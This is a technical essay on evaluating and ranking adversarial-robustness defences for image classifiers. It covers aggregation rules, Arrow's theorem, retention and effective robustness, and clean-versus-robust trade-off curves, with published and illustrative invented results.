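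Someone worried about security might prefer to score each method by its lowest accuracy. B would then rank first with 24%, followed by A with 20% and C with 0%. But robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy and usually falls as the radius grows, so the lowest accuracy is nearly always the one at the largest radius. This score is sensible if the attacker will use that radius, but it leaves out every other result, including A's 14-point lead in clean accuracy.

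Scoring each method by its lowest ratio to the best result takes the other settings into account again, but the scores also depend on the pool of methods again. A leads B by 0.833 to 0.800 under this rule. If a new method reached 40% robust accuracy at 16/255 but was not the best at any other setting, B would lead A by 0.600 to 0.500.

### Ranks and win counts

Ranks remove differences in difficulty entirely, because the best method on a measure gets rank 1 whether its accuracy is 90% or 9%. A ranks first on both clean measures and second on both robust ones, and B does the reverse, so both have an average rank of 1.5. When we add C, an undefended network, it ranks first on clean accuracy and last on robust accuracy. A is then second on every measure, and all three methods have an average rank of 2, so average rank cannot distinguish C from the two robust networks.

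Average ranks can also change with the pool. Suppose A's developers include a weaker variant of A, one point below it on every measure. The variant comes between A and B on clean accuracy and below both on robust accuracy. A's average rank stays at 1.5, but B's worsens from 1.5 to 2. If B's developers include a weaker variant of B instead, B wins by the same margin. Papers often include weaker variants of their own method to show what each component contributes, so they can easily shift the ranks by accident.

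*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) warns about such variants and shows that the problem extends to statistical tests. Under the mean-ranks test, two algorithms differ significantly if their average ranks over many datasets are far enough apart. In one artificial example, two algorithms have 50% and 80% accuracy on ten datasets and swap these accuracies on another ten. Compared alone, they have the same average accuracy and average rank. Adding three other algorithms to the comparison makes the average ranks of the first two differ by 1.5, which exceeds the significance threshold of 1.4.

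Extra algorithms can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 datasets, a test that used only the two algorithms of interest detected their difference 94% of the time, but the mean-ranks test detected it less than 5% of the time when three much better algorithms were in the pool. On real data, whether two versions of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, differed significantly depended on which two other classifiers were in the pool. The difference was significant in seven of the ten possible pools.

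Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two algorithms being compared. The sign test counts how often each one wins, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the relative sizes of the differences. For the two versions of naive Bayes, the Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.0002 in every pool. But these tests need many datasets. With the four measures for A and B, the sign test could not reach the usual 5% level even if one method won all four.

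Counting pairwise wins gives the same order as average ranks, because a method's rank on a measure is one plus the number of methods that beat it. Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models and nine tasks, in which two models tie for the lead with ten wins each. Adding a fourth model breaks the tie, even though the order of the original three stays the same on every task, because one leader beats the new model on six tasks and the other beats it on all nine. On TabArena, a tabular benchmark, Tschalzev and colleagues found that average ranks, win rates and Elo ratings (a scoring system from chess) put the models in nearly identical orders. Agreement among these three scores is therefore weak evidence that a ranking is sound.

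Counting only first places is worse. A and B have two first places each, but once C is included, it takes both of A's. A then has none, and B and C tie for the lead.

Zhang and Hardt also tested how far additional models can disturb real win-rate rankings. They took the top fifth of the models on each of 11 leaderboards, then searched the remaining models for a set that would most disturb the order when added. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one of the top models moved at least half of the greatest possible distance. However, seven of the leaderboards had only 26 models, so the top fifth was about five models and half of the greatest distance was only two places.

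### Average ranks over 46 datasets

Ranks are most useful when there are many datasets of very different difficulty. *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues, 2021) uses them to compare six training methods on 46 datasets from UCI, a public archive of mostly small tables of data. The methods included PGD training against ℓ∞ attacks; RUB, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss under ℓ1 attacks; and aRUB, which approximates such a bound by treating the network's outputs as linear near each input. For each test radius, the paper uses validation data to choose each method's settings, including its training radius.

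The method with the best average rank across datasets changed with the radius. At radii below 0.1 standard deviations of each feature, the ℓ∞ versions of aRUB and PGD ranked best. PGD led alone over a narrow range above that, and RUB led at larger radii. The pattern was similar for all the attacks tested. Averaging over radii as well would have hidden this change.

Bertsimas and colleagues' results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, show that ranks omit the size of the gap between methods. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, the two best methods had 87.8% and 86.9% robust accuracy. At a radius of 1, the top two had 55.8% and 31.2%. Both gaps count as one place in a ranking. The larger gap may be exaggerated, because the robust accuracy of the leading method, RUB, fell by less than half a percentage point between radii of 0.3 and 1. Such a flat curve can mean that the attack is failing, and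 the study used only PGD and single-step attacks with default settings.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

If adding a weaker variant of A changes the order of A and B, the ranking rule violates a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition requires the order of two methods to depend only on how each measure orders those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow used this condition in a 1950 theorem about voting. The theorem applies to benchmarks if we treat each measure as a voter who ranks the methods.

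Suppose that there are at least two measures and three methods, and that a rule must turn every possible set of rankings into one overall ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- If every measure ranks one method above another, the overall ranking does too.
- No single measure always decides the order.
- Irrelevant alternatives have no influence.

Average ranks satisfy all but the last. Pairwise majority, which puts one method above another if more measures favour it, satisfies all three but does not always produce a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* gives an example from a language-model benchmark that records accuracy, response time and output length. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another, so pairwise majority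 cannot rank them. Such cycles occurred in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

As Zhang and Hardt point out, the theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone, not to rules that use numerical scores. Raw averages and geometric means both keep the order of A and B when C is added, respect unanimous agreement and let no single measure always decide. They violate Arrow's strict condition, because a larger lead on one measure can reverse the overall order of two methods even if every measure still ranks them as before, but few people would object to that. These rules require an assumption about how much a gain on one measure is worth on another, which Arrow's theorem does not provide.

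Rules based on rankings can still work on a particular table, despite the theorem. *Beyond Arrow* proves that majorities produce a consistent order under certain conditions. One such condition is that the methods can be placed on a line so that each measure's ranking peaks at one method and falls steadily on either side. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics tested.

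It also holds for our three methods if we place them in the order C, A, B, since clean accuracy favours C, robust accuracy favours B, and A is in the middle for both. But a consistent order may not be useful, because the winner depends on how many radii we test. With two clean and two robust measures, every pair ties. With one clean and two robust measures, B beats A and A beats C.

The table applies each rule to the four accuracies:

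| Rule | A and B | C, when added | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio to A | B wins, 1.004 to 1 | 0.595 | Order of A and B in any pool | Independence from the baseline |
| Mean ratio to B | A wins, 1.020 to 1 | 0.696 | Order of A and B in any pool | Independence from the baseline |
| Geometric mean | A wins, 48.5% to 48.2% | 0% | Same order for any pool or reference | Stability when accuracies are near zero |
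| Raw average | A wins, 55.5% to 52.5% | 46.0% | Same order in any pool; sizes of differences in points | Balance between settings with wide and narrow gaps |
| Lowest accuracy | B wins, 24% to 20% | 0% | Same order in any pool; protection in the hardest setting | Nearly all other results |
| Average rank or total pairwise wins | Tie | Three-way tie | Equal influence for easy and hard settings | Sizes of differences; independence from the pool |
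| Number of first places | Tie, 2 each | B and C have 2, A has 0 | Record of which methods are best somewhere | Sizes of differences; independence from the pool |
| Pairwise majority | Tie | Every pair ties | Result for each pair in any pool | Sizes of differences; sometimes any overall order |

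## Can robust accuracy be corrected for clean accuracy?

The rules in the table above treat clean accuracy as a second result alongside robust accuracy. Some researchers instead try to remove the influence of clean accuracy from robust accuracy, so that the corrected number measures only robustness. At 8/255, B misclassifies 20% of the images before any attack, and it can seem unfair to count those mistakes against its robustness.

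### Retention and the drop

The simplest correction divides a model's robust accuracy by its clean accuracy. The result is the model's retention, the share of its correct answers that stay correct under attack. At 8/255, A retains 46/86 = 53.5% and B retains 50/80 = 62.5%. At 16/255, A retains 28.6% and B retains 42.9%.

Retention is closely related to the attack success rate. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy minus boundary error, so

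$$\text{retention}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{boundary error}}{\text{clean accuracy}}=1-\frac{\text{boundary error}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

The last fraction is the attack success rate on correctly classified images, which for A is 40/86 = 46.5%. The denominator of any published success rate is worth checking, because the same attack on A could be reported as 40%, the share of all images it changes from right to wrong, or as 54%, the share of all images misclassified under attack.

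There are good reasons to exclude images that the model misclassifies before the attack when the attack itself is the subject. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), which studies the paths that PGD takes from the original image to the altered one, excludes these images because their paths could distort the statistics without showing any vulnerability to the attack. It still counts all test inputs when measuring robust accuracy.

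Retention is much less suitable for ranking defences. A classifier that always gives the same answer has equal clean and robust accuracy, so its retention is 100% at every radius.

Useful classifiers have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose A classified four more images in every hundred correctly, and one of the four withstood the attack. A would then have 90% clean and 47% robust accuracy, which is better on both measures, but its retention would fall from 53.5% to 52.2%. Retention falls whenever the newly correct images withstand the attack less often than the images the model already classified correctly. This is probably common, since the images a model learns last tend to be hard.

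Published models show the effect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, evaluated 706 robust models with an attack that gives results close to AutoAttack's in about a thirtieth of the time. These are the six most robust of the 20 CIFAR-10 models in their main table, at 8/255, with the retention and the drop from clean to robust accuracy added:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Retention | Drop (points) |
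|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, larger network | 93.2% | 70.7% | 75.9% | 22.5 |
| AS | 95.2% | 69.5% | 73.0% | 25.7 |
| DKL | 92.1% | 67.7% | 73.5% | 24.4 |
| BDM, smaller network | 92.4% | 67.3% | 72.8% | 25.1 |
| FDA | 92.2% | 66.7% | 72.3% | 25.5 |
| DDPM | 88.7% | 66.2% | 74.6% | 22.5 |

All five other models dominate DDPM, yet DDPM has the second-highest retention.

The gap between the models can be much larger. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested two adversarially trained ImageNet networks with the same architecture against four weak PGD attacks. The network trained at 8/255 had 47.9% clean accuracy and averaged 47.0% under attack, so it retained 98% of its clean accuracy. The one trained at 4/255 was at least 13 points better on both measures, with 62.4% and about 60%, but it retained about 96%. Results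 in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) include a similar reversal under AutoAttack at 4/255. One ImageNet model has 79.1% clean accuracy and 53.1% robust accuracy, so it retains 67.1%. Another has 73.4% and 50.1%, so it retains 68.3%. With only 1,000 test images, that difference in retention could be due to chance.

A minimum clean accuracy would exclude the constant classifier. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) takes this approach for unattacked images from new sources. Its definition of robustness excludes models with low or medium accuracy and requires the others to keep at least 90% of their accuracy on these images. But a minimum would not help with DDPM, whose clean accuracy of 88.7% would pass any reasonable threshold.

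The drop from clean to robust accuracy has the same fault, because it equals the boundary error and is therefore zero for the constant classifier. It is also more sensitive than retention, since it grows whenever a model gains more points of clean accuracy than of robust accuracy. The improvement to A above would raise A's drop from 40 to 43 points.

A large drop in robust accuracy may also mean only that the model started with more of it. Li and colleagues report that the more robust a model is on ordinary test images, the more robustness it loses when the images or the type of attack change. The most robust model in their main table falls from 70.7% to 40.1%, a drop of 30.6 points, and the least robust falls from 43.3% to 25.0%, a drop of 18.3 points. But both models keep about 57% of their original robust accuracy.

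### Testing on images that every model gets right

Retention is measured on a different set of images for each model. A's denominator contains the 86% of clean images that A classifies correctly, and B's contains the 80% that B classifies correctly. If B misclassifies the hardest images, its denominator excludes them, but A's includes any that A classifies correctly, and a successful attack on those lowers A's retention.

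We could instead test both models only on the images that both classify correctly. The published accuracies do not tell us what the result would be, because it depends on which images the two models share. Both of these cases, with 100 images, match the accuracies of A and B at 8/255:

| Who is right before the attack | Case 1: images | A robust | B robust | Case 2: images | A robust | B robust |
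|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 78 | 45 | 49 | 70 | 45 | 42 |
| Only A | 8 | 1 | – | 16 | 1 | – |
| Only B | 2 | – | 1 | 10 | – | 8 |
| Neither | 12 | – | – | 4 | – | – |

On the shared images, B leads by 62.8% to 57.7% in the first case, but A leads by 64.3% to 60.0% in the second. A researcher needs the results for each image to know which case holds.

The common subset gives every model the same denominator, so a model no longer looks more robust than the others just because it misclassifies hard images even without an attack. But the subset leaves out images that only some of the models classify correctly without an attack. In the second case, it excludes eight images that B classifies correctly under attack and A misclassifies even when they are unchanged. Robust accuracy over the whole test set also uses the same images for both models, and it counts those eight in B's favor.

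The subset also depends on which classifiers are compared, and it can be no larger than the set of images that the least accurate one classifies correctly. If one classifier always predicts "cat", the subset can contain only pictures of cats, and that classifier has 100% robust accuracy on them.

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, used a common subset to study transfer, where an attacker alters an image to fool one model and then tries it on another. Only 19,025 images, about 38% of the ImageNet validation set, were classified correctly by all seven models. AlexNet, one of the seven, has 56.5% clean accuracy in Taori and colleagues' table, so it alone excludes over two fifths of the images. Ozbulak and colleagues call their study a best-case analysis, because the filter removes hard images.

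Even within this subset, ordinary noise or a change in contrast, without any attack, changed the predicted label of about half of the images on at least one model. The success rate of transfer attacks varied by up to 12.5% depending on which 1,000 images were drawn at random. Success rates may vary less for attacks aimed directly at each model, but this result is a good reason to publish the list of images along with any score on a common subset.

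### The cost compared with a standard model

Another approach leaves robust accuracy uncorrected and measures how much a defence reduces clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated this for 186 models from RobustBench by subtracting the clean accuracy of a standard model (one trained without attacked images) from that of each robust model. A negative difference means that the robust model is less accurate on clean images.

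The result depends on which standard model is used as the reference, so Bunzel uses several. Three reference accuracies come from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that collects published results: the best, the median, and the median of the top ten. Bunzel computes each with and without models that used extra training data. The fourth is the best accuracy published by the end of the robust model's year. The fifth is the accuracy of a standard network with the same architecture, or a related architecture if no figure was available for the same one.

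The table gives mean gaps in percentage points, with the number of models in brackets where it differs from the whole track:

| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 (96) | −7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9) |
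| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

The gaps to the top-ten median range from −7.50 to −27.19 points. Matching the year makes a difference of at most 0.12 points, because the best standard models appeared early and remained the most accurate. The ten most robust models in each track are closer to the best standard model than the average robust model is, but they still trail it by 5.7 to 21.2 points on average.

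Bunzel deliberately keeps the gap, which measures the clean accuracy lost, separate from robust accuracy, and argues that combining them into a single number would hide information. For example, the ratio of robust accuracy gained to clean accuracy lost can favour a nearly defenceless network. Suppose that a standard network has 95% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. At 8/255, A gains 46 robust points and loses 9 clean points, a ratio of 5.1, while B gains 50 and loses 15, a ratio of 3.3. A network with 94.9% clean and 5% robust accuracy would have a ratio of 50, far higher than either.

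The gap is also an unreliable way to rank models by clean accuracy unless they are measured against the same standard accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a small network with 62% clean accuracy would be about 11 points below a standard accuracy of 72.92%, and a larger one with 68% would be about 13 points below 80.75%. The larger network would have the larger gap even though it is more accurate.

### How well do the references match?

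The best standard models often differ from the robust ones in architecture and training data, so the accuracy gap between them reflects much more than adversarial training. Filtering out models that used extra data doesn't change the best accuracy on any of the three datasets (99.50%, 96.08% and 91.00%). The ImageNet value belongs to CoCa, which was pretrained on billions of images from outside ImageNet, so the filter evidently missed some extra data. The CIFAR leaderboards also have only 20 to 22 entries, so a few additions or removals could change their medians.

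The architecture-matched gap is a closer measure of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, but 94 of its 184 matches use a related architecture rather than the same one. For WideResNet-70-16, a large convolutional network, Bunzel found no published standard accuracy and used the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34% on CIFAR-10. In the ℓ2 track, one robust WideResNet-70-16 exceeds this reference by 0.17 points. Adversarial training may still have lowered its accuracy, because a standard network of the full size might be more accurate than the smaller one. All nine exact matches in that track fall below their references.

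The CIFAR-100 result appears to contain an error. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, reportedly 20.21 points below WideResNet-40-8. The reference accuracy must therefore be 95.34%, which is WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The gap would be about 5.6 points if the reference were WideResNet-28-10's 80.75% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

At least one more CIFAR-100 model seems to be affected. The largest architecture-matched gap in the track is −34.48 points, and every model in the track has at least 53.83% clean accuracy, so the reference accuracy for that gap must be at least 88.3%. The mean gap for exact matches, −13.96 points, is safer, but it covers only ten of the 38 models.

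A robust model and its standard reference may differ in training recipe and data even when they share an architecture. For ImageNet, Bunzel uses many reference networks trained with an older recipe, although newer weights exist, and 26.5% of the robust models in the main CIFAR-10 track used extra data. Both choices could make the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training look smaller than it is. A fair estimate would require training each network twice with the same data and recipe, once with attacks and once without. Bunzel proposes evaluating all the models under one protocol and training the missing standard networks.

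### Effective robustness

Statisticians often correct for a variable by fitting a trend and measuring how far each point falls from it. Taori and colleagues did this in 2020 for distribution shift, where the test images come from a different source than the training images. Models that are more accurate on the original test set are usually also more accurate on images from the new source, so an improvement on the new images may only mean that a model is better in general.

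They fitted the trend to standard models, 78 in all, and defined the effective robustness of a model f as

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}(f)\big)$$

where β gives the accuracy on the new images that the trend predicts from accuracy on the original ones. The trend is a straight line after each accuracy p becomes its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If the trend predicts 70% for a model that reaches 74%, its effective robustness is 4 points.

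The share of the variation that the line explains (r²) was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, a new test set collected in the same way as the original, and 0.83 for one set of video frames. Because the fit varies, users of the method have to check it each time. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) confirms a strong linear relationship among its baseline models before measuring effective robustness. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits separate lines for models trained on different data.

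A model can have high effective robustness and still be worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model with 80% accuracy on the original test set and 75% on the new one, compared with a model that has 90% and 76%. They want to call the first more robust, although the second is more accurate on both sets. They therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the new images compared with the same model before the intervention, and look for interventions that improve both effective and relative robustness.

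Adversarial training often improved either a network's accuracy relative to the trend or its accuracy relative to the standard network, but not both. On a test of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks scored on average 4.3 points above the trend but 8.5 points below the standard network.

### Fitting a trend to accuracy under attack

Taori and colleagues also applied effective robustness to adversarial attacks on ImageNet, but only at small radii (0.5/255 and 2/255 in ℓ∞, 0.1 and 0.5 in ℓ2). They were testing whether robustness to attacks predicts robustness to natural changes, not which defence is best. Robustness to attacks was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but strongly correlated with it on two sets of neighbouring video frames (0.84 and 0.70).

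Even for standard models, clean accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy under these four attacks. FixPNASNet has 83.7% clean accuracy and averages 22.8% under attack, while EfficientNet-B4 has 82.2% and averages 37.1%. ResNet-50's clean accuracy is almost 20 points higher than AlexNet's, yet ResNet-50 averages 21.2% under attack and AlexNet 24.1%. Residuals from such a loose trend would largely reflect differences between architectures.

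At the usual radii, the correction has almost no effect. Standard models have almost no robust accuracy there, so the trend predicts about zero for every model, and effective robustness is about equal to robust accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives ℓ∞ robustness as an example of a shift without a linear trend for the same reason.

Li and colleagues avoid this by fitting a trend only to robust models. They use ordinary robust accuracy to predict robust accuracy when the images or attacks change, and they find a strong linear relationship for many of these changes. The trend can identify models that perform unusually well under these changes, but it does not correct for clean accuracy, which the fit does not include.

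To make that correction, we could fit a straight line of robust accuracy against clean accuracy for a pool of robust models. If the line has slope w, ranking models by their residuals is the same as ranking them by

$$\text{robust accuracy}-w\times\text{clean accuracy}$$

With w = 0, the corrected score is ordinary robust accuracy. With w = 1, it ranks models by the drop from clean to robust accuracy, smallest first, and with w = −1 it is the sum of the two accuracies. The sign of the slope w determines whether a model's clean accuracy raises or lowers its score.

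Across published models, robust accuracy tends to rise with clean accuracy, probably because better architectures and more training data raise both. A least-squares line through the 20 CIFAR-10 models in Li and colleagues' main table has a slope of 1.85 and an r² of 0.81. Correcting with this line would lower a model's score by 1.85 points for each additional point of clean accuracy. DDPM, which five of the other models dominate, would have the highest residual, at 5.6 points. B's lead over A at 8/255 would grow from 4 points to 15, because the line predicts much lower robust accuracy for a model with 80% clean accuracy.

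The slope is often negative when one method's settings change. For example, the accuracies de Jorge and colleagues measured when they enlarged GradAlign's training radius give a slope of −0.29. With that slope, B's lead over A would shrink to 2.3 points, and any slope below −0.67 would put A ahead.

A fit therefore assumes that the chosen pool shows how robust a model with a given clean accuracy should be. It also assumes that the same relationship holds for the models being tested, even those whose clean accuracy lies outside the pool's range, as B's does here. A narrow pool can show a regular trend that doesn't hold more widely. Li and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier linear trend in RobustBench, which came from 39 models in only two architecture families. If A and B were tuned to the same clean accuracy, no slope would be needed, because w × clean accuracy would be equal for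 both.

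## How can methods be compared over their whole trade-off?

A trained network has one clean accuracy and one robust accuracy, but changing the training method's settings can usually produce networks with other pairs of accuracies. These pairs form the method's trade-off curve. In earlier sections we compared A and B at one setting each, so B's lower clean accuracy might reflect the setting chosen rather than a limit of the method.

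### Settings that move a method along its curve

TRADES has a setting for this purpose. Its loss adds two terms:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)$$

The left term penalises mistakes on the unmodified image. In the right term, D measures how much an attack changes the network's predicted probabilities f, and β sets the weight given to that change. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced TRADES, found that raising β lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy barely fell on MNIST. They used a β of 1 or 6 in their other experiments.

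The training radius can serve the same purpose while the test radius stays fixed. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, tried slightly larger training radii for PGD and tested every network at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% |
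| PGD | 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% |
| PGD | 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% |

At equal training radii, TRADES is 1.1 points more robust than PGD. Against PGD at 9.6/255, the lead shrinks to 0.1 points, and PGD has the higher clean accuracy. Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES came from where the two networks sat on their curves. (Clean accuracy does not fall steadily in the PGD rows, but it varied by about 1.2 points between repeated runs at 8/255.)

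Training at a much larger radius can lower both a method's clean accuracy and its robustness. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, doubled the radius from 8/255 to 16/255. For TRADES, clean accuracy fell from 80.5% to 75.3%, and accuracy under a gradient-based attack at 16/255 fell from 19.3% to 10.1%. For PGD training, clean accuracy fell from 81.1% to 64.9%, but accuracy under the same attack rose from 15.8% to 26.7%.

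Changing a setting can raise or lower clean and robust accuracy together instead of trading one for the other. In *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023), both accuracies mostly rose and then fell together as the weight on a penalty increased from 0.05 to 0.4. A setting that is worse than another on both measures doesn't belong on the trade-off curve, because nobody would choose it.

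### Mixing two classifiers after training

Combining a robust network with a standard one also gives new points on the trade-off, without any training. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) averages the probabilities that the two networks give each label, with weight α on the robust network and 1 − α on the standard one. The user can change α at any time.

Suppose an attack makes the standard network completely certain of a wrong label. If the robust network gives the correct label probability p and that wrong label probability q, the mixture gives them αp and αq + 1 − α. The correct label still wins if

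$$p-q>\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With α = 0.8, the robust network needs a lead of 0.25. With α below one half, no lead is large enough.

The mixture works because robust networks tend to be much more confident in their correct predictions than in their wrong ones, even under attack. On clean images, the standard network can therefore correct the robust network's low-confidence mistakes. MixedNUTS widens this confidence gap with a formula that has three adjustable numbers. Bai and colleagues choose these numbers and α by attacking the robust network on a small set of images, then trying 512 combinations. For CIFAR-100, the attack took about an hour on 1,000 images and the search took ten seconds.

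On CIFAR-100, the mixture's clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust network, and its robust accuracy was only 0.87 points lower. However, users have to run two networks for every image. MixedNUTS also rounds the standard network's probabilities to 0 or 1, which removes the gradients that many attacks need, so the robust accuracy is only as reliable as the special attacks that Bai and colleagues built to get around this. The curve also describes a pair of networks, so it is little help in comparing training methods unless every method is paired with the same standard network.

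### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

The Pareto frontier of a group of models consists of the models that no other model in the group dominates. Anyone who cares only about the measures being compared can ignore the rest.

Checking whether one method dominates another doesn't require weighting clean accuracy against robust accuracy, but a claim of dominance is weak if each method has only one point on its trade-off curve. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) report in *Certified Training* that their method, SABR, dominates earlier certified training methods. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SABR had 52.4% clean and 35.1% certified accuracy, while a rival, FastIBP, had 48.9% and 35.0%.

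Nurlanov and colleagues later tuned FastIBP by giving the ordinary loss on clean images a weight of 0.8 instead of 0. Its clean accuracy rose to 62.8%, while its average certified radius fell only slightly, from 41.2% to 40.7% of the maximum radius. SABR's average certified radius was 42.5%. SABR dominates the untuned network on these two measures but not the tuned one. The comparison is a little unfair to SABR because they certified every network with a simple technique that misses much of SABR's robustness.

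### Comparing at equal clean accuracy

If two methods reach the same clean accuracy, we can compare their robust accuracies directly, without deciding what a clean point is worth. The procedure is:

1. Train each method at several settings, with the same architecture, data and number of runs.
2. On validation images, which are separate from the test images, choose when to stop each training run and discard dominated settings.
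3. Measure both accuracies of the remaining networks on the test images, with the strongest attack available.
4. Join each method's neighbouring points with straight lines.
5. Choose a clean accuracy that both curves reach and read off the two robust accuracies. Repeat at other levels.

Choosing networks by their results on the test images instead would favour those that did well on those images by chance. Using a weak attack in step 2 can also lead to choosing the wrong network.

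For example, suppose A and B have three settings each, and the resulting six networks are all tested at 8/255. Each method's middle setting gives its network from the earlier sections. All six networks are invented.

| Method | Setting | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weak | 88% | 42% |
| A | Middle | 86% | 46% |
| A | Strong | 78% | 50% |
| B | Weak | 84% | 45% |
| B | Middle | 80% | 50% |
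| B | Strong | 76% | 52% |

The curves overlap from 78% to 84% clean accuracy. At 82%, A is halfway between its middle and strong settings, so linear interpolation gives (46 + 50)/2 = 48% robust accuracy. At the same clean accuracy, B is halfway between its weak and middle settings, which gives 47.5%.

| Clean accuracy | A, robust | B, robust | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 47.0% | 45.0% | A by 2.0 |
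| 82% | 48.0% | 47.5% | A by 0.5 |
| 80% | 49.0% | 50.0% | B by 1.0 |
| 78% | 50.0% | 51.0% | B by 1.0 |

The curves cross at about 81.3% clean accuracy. A is better for someone who needs more than that, and B is better for someone who can accept less. A comparison at 84% alone would have shown only A's advantage.

The frontier of the six networks contains A's weak and middle settings and B's middle and strong ones. A's middle setting dominates B's weak one, and B's middle setting dominates A's strong one.

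### What the straight lines mean

A network trained at an intermediate setting might land above or below the line. But we can always reach the line by choosing between the two trained networks at random.

Suppose networks 1 and 2 have clean accuracies C₁ and C₂ and robust accuracies R₁ and R₂. After the attacker submits each input, we use network 1 with probability q and network 2 otherwise. The expected accuracy on unmodified images is exactly qC₁ + (1 − q)C₂. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) expresses the same fact in terms of average loss.

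For attacked images, let $a_i$ be 1 if network 1 classifies image i correctly under every allowed change, and 0 otherwise. Define $b_i$ the same way for network 2. Whatever change δ the attacker submits, the chance of a correct answer is

$$q\,\mathbf{1}[\text{1 is right on } x_i+\delta]+(1-q)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{2 is right on } x_i+\delta]\;\ge\; q\,a_i+(1-q)\,b_i$$

This holds because $a_i$ can be 1 only if network 1 is right on this particular change as well, and likewise for $b_i$ and network 2. It holds for every δ, so it also holds for the worst one. Averaging over the test images gives

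$$\text{expected robust accuracy}\;\ge\; qR_1+(1-q)R_2$$

*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) defines error as the probability of a wrong answer under the worst allowed change, and expected accuracy here follows that definition.

The mixture does better than the line when both networks can be fooled on some image but no single change to that image fools both. An attacker who can't predict which network will be used then has to guess which one to attack. If the attacker can predict it, they can attack each network separately, and the mixture falls exactly on the line. The guarantee fails if the attacker can retry until the weaker network is used, or if the choice of network depends on the submitted image in a way the attacker can exploit.

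*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives a limit on how much randomly mixing networks can help. With two networks, the mixture's robust error cannot be lower than the better network's robust error or half of the other's, whichever is smaller. For the middle settings of A and B, with robust errors of 54% and 50%, the limit is 27%. The mixture could therefore have up to 73% robust accuracy, but only in the extreme case where no single change to an input fools both networks.

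Random mixing can also combine models from different methods. Using A's middle setting for a random third of the inputs and B's for the rest gives 82% clean accuracy and at least 48.7% robust accuracy, which is higher than the 48% for A alone and 47.5% for B alone at the same clean accuracy.

If we chose at random between a robust network with 70% clean and 40% robust accuracy and a standard one with 90% and 0%, we would have to use the standard network for 39% of the inputs to gain 7.86 clean points over the robust network, and we would lose almost 16 robust points. MixedNUTS lost less than one robust point for the same clean gain, because it relies on how confident the robust network is about each image.

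### Published comparisons at equal clean accuracy

Addepalli and colleagues looked for settings that would give each of their baselines about 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their own method, OA-AT, trains with large perturbations but does not insist on the original label when a perturbation may have changed what the image shows. These are the results for ResNet-18, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

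| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.38% | 48.68% | 17.00% |
| TRADES | 80.53% | 49.42% | 18.23% |
| AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.23% |
| OA-AT | 80.24% | 50.88% | 22.05% |
| FAT | 84.36% | 48.14% | 14.22% |

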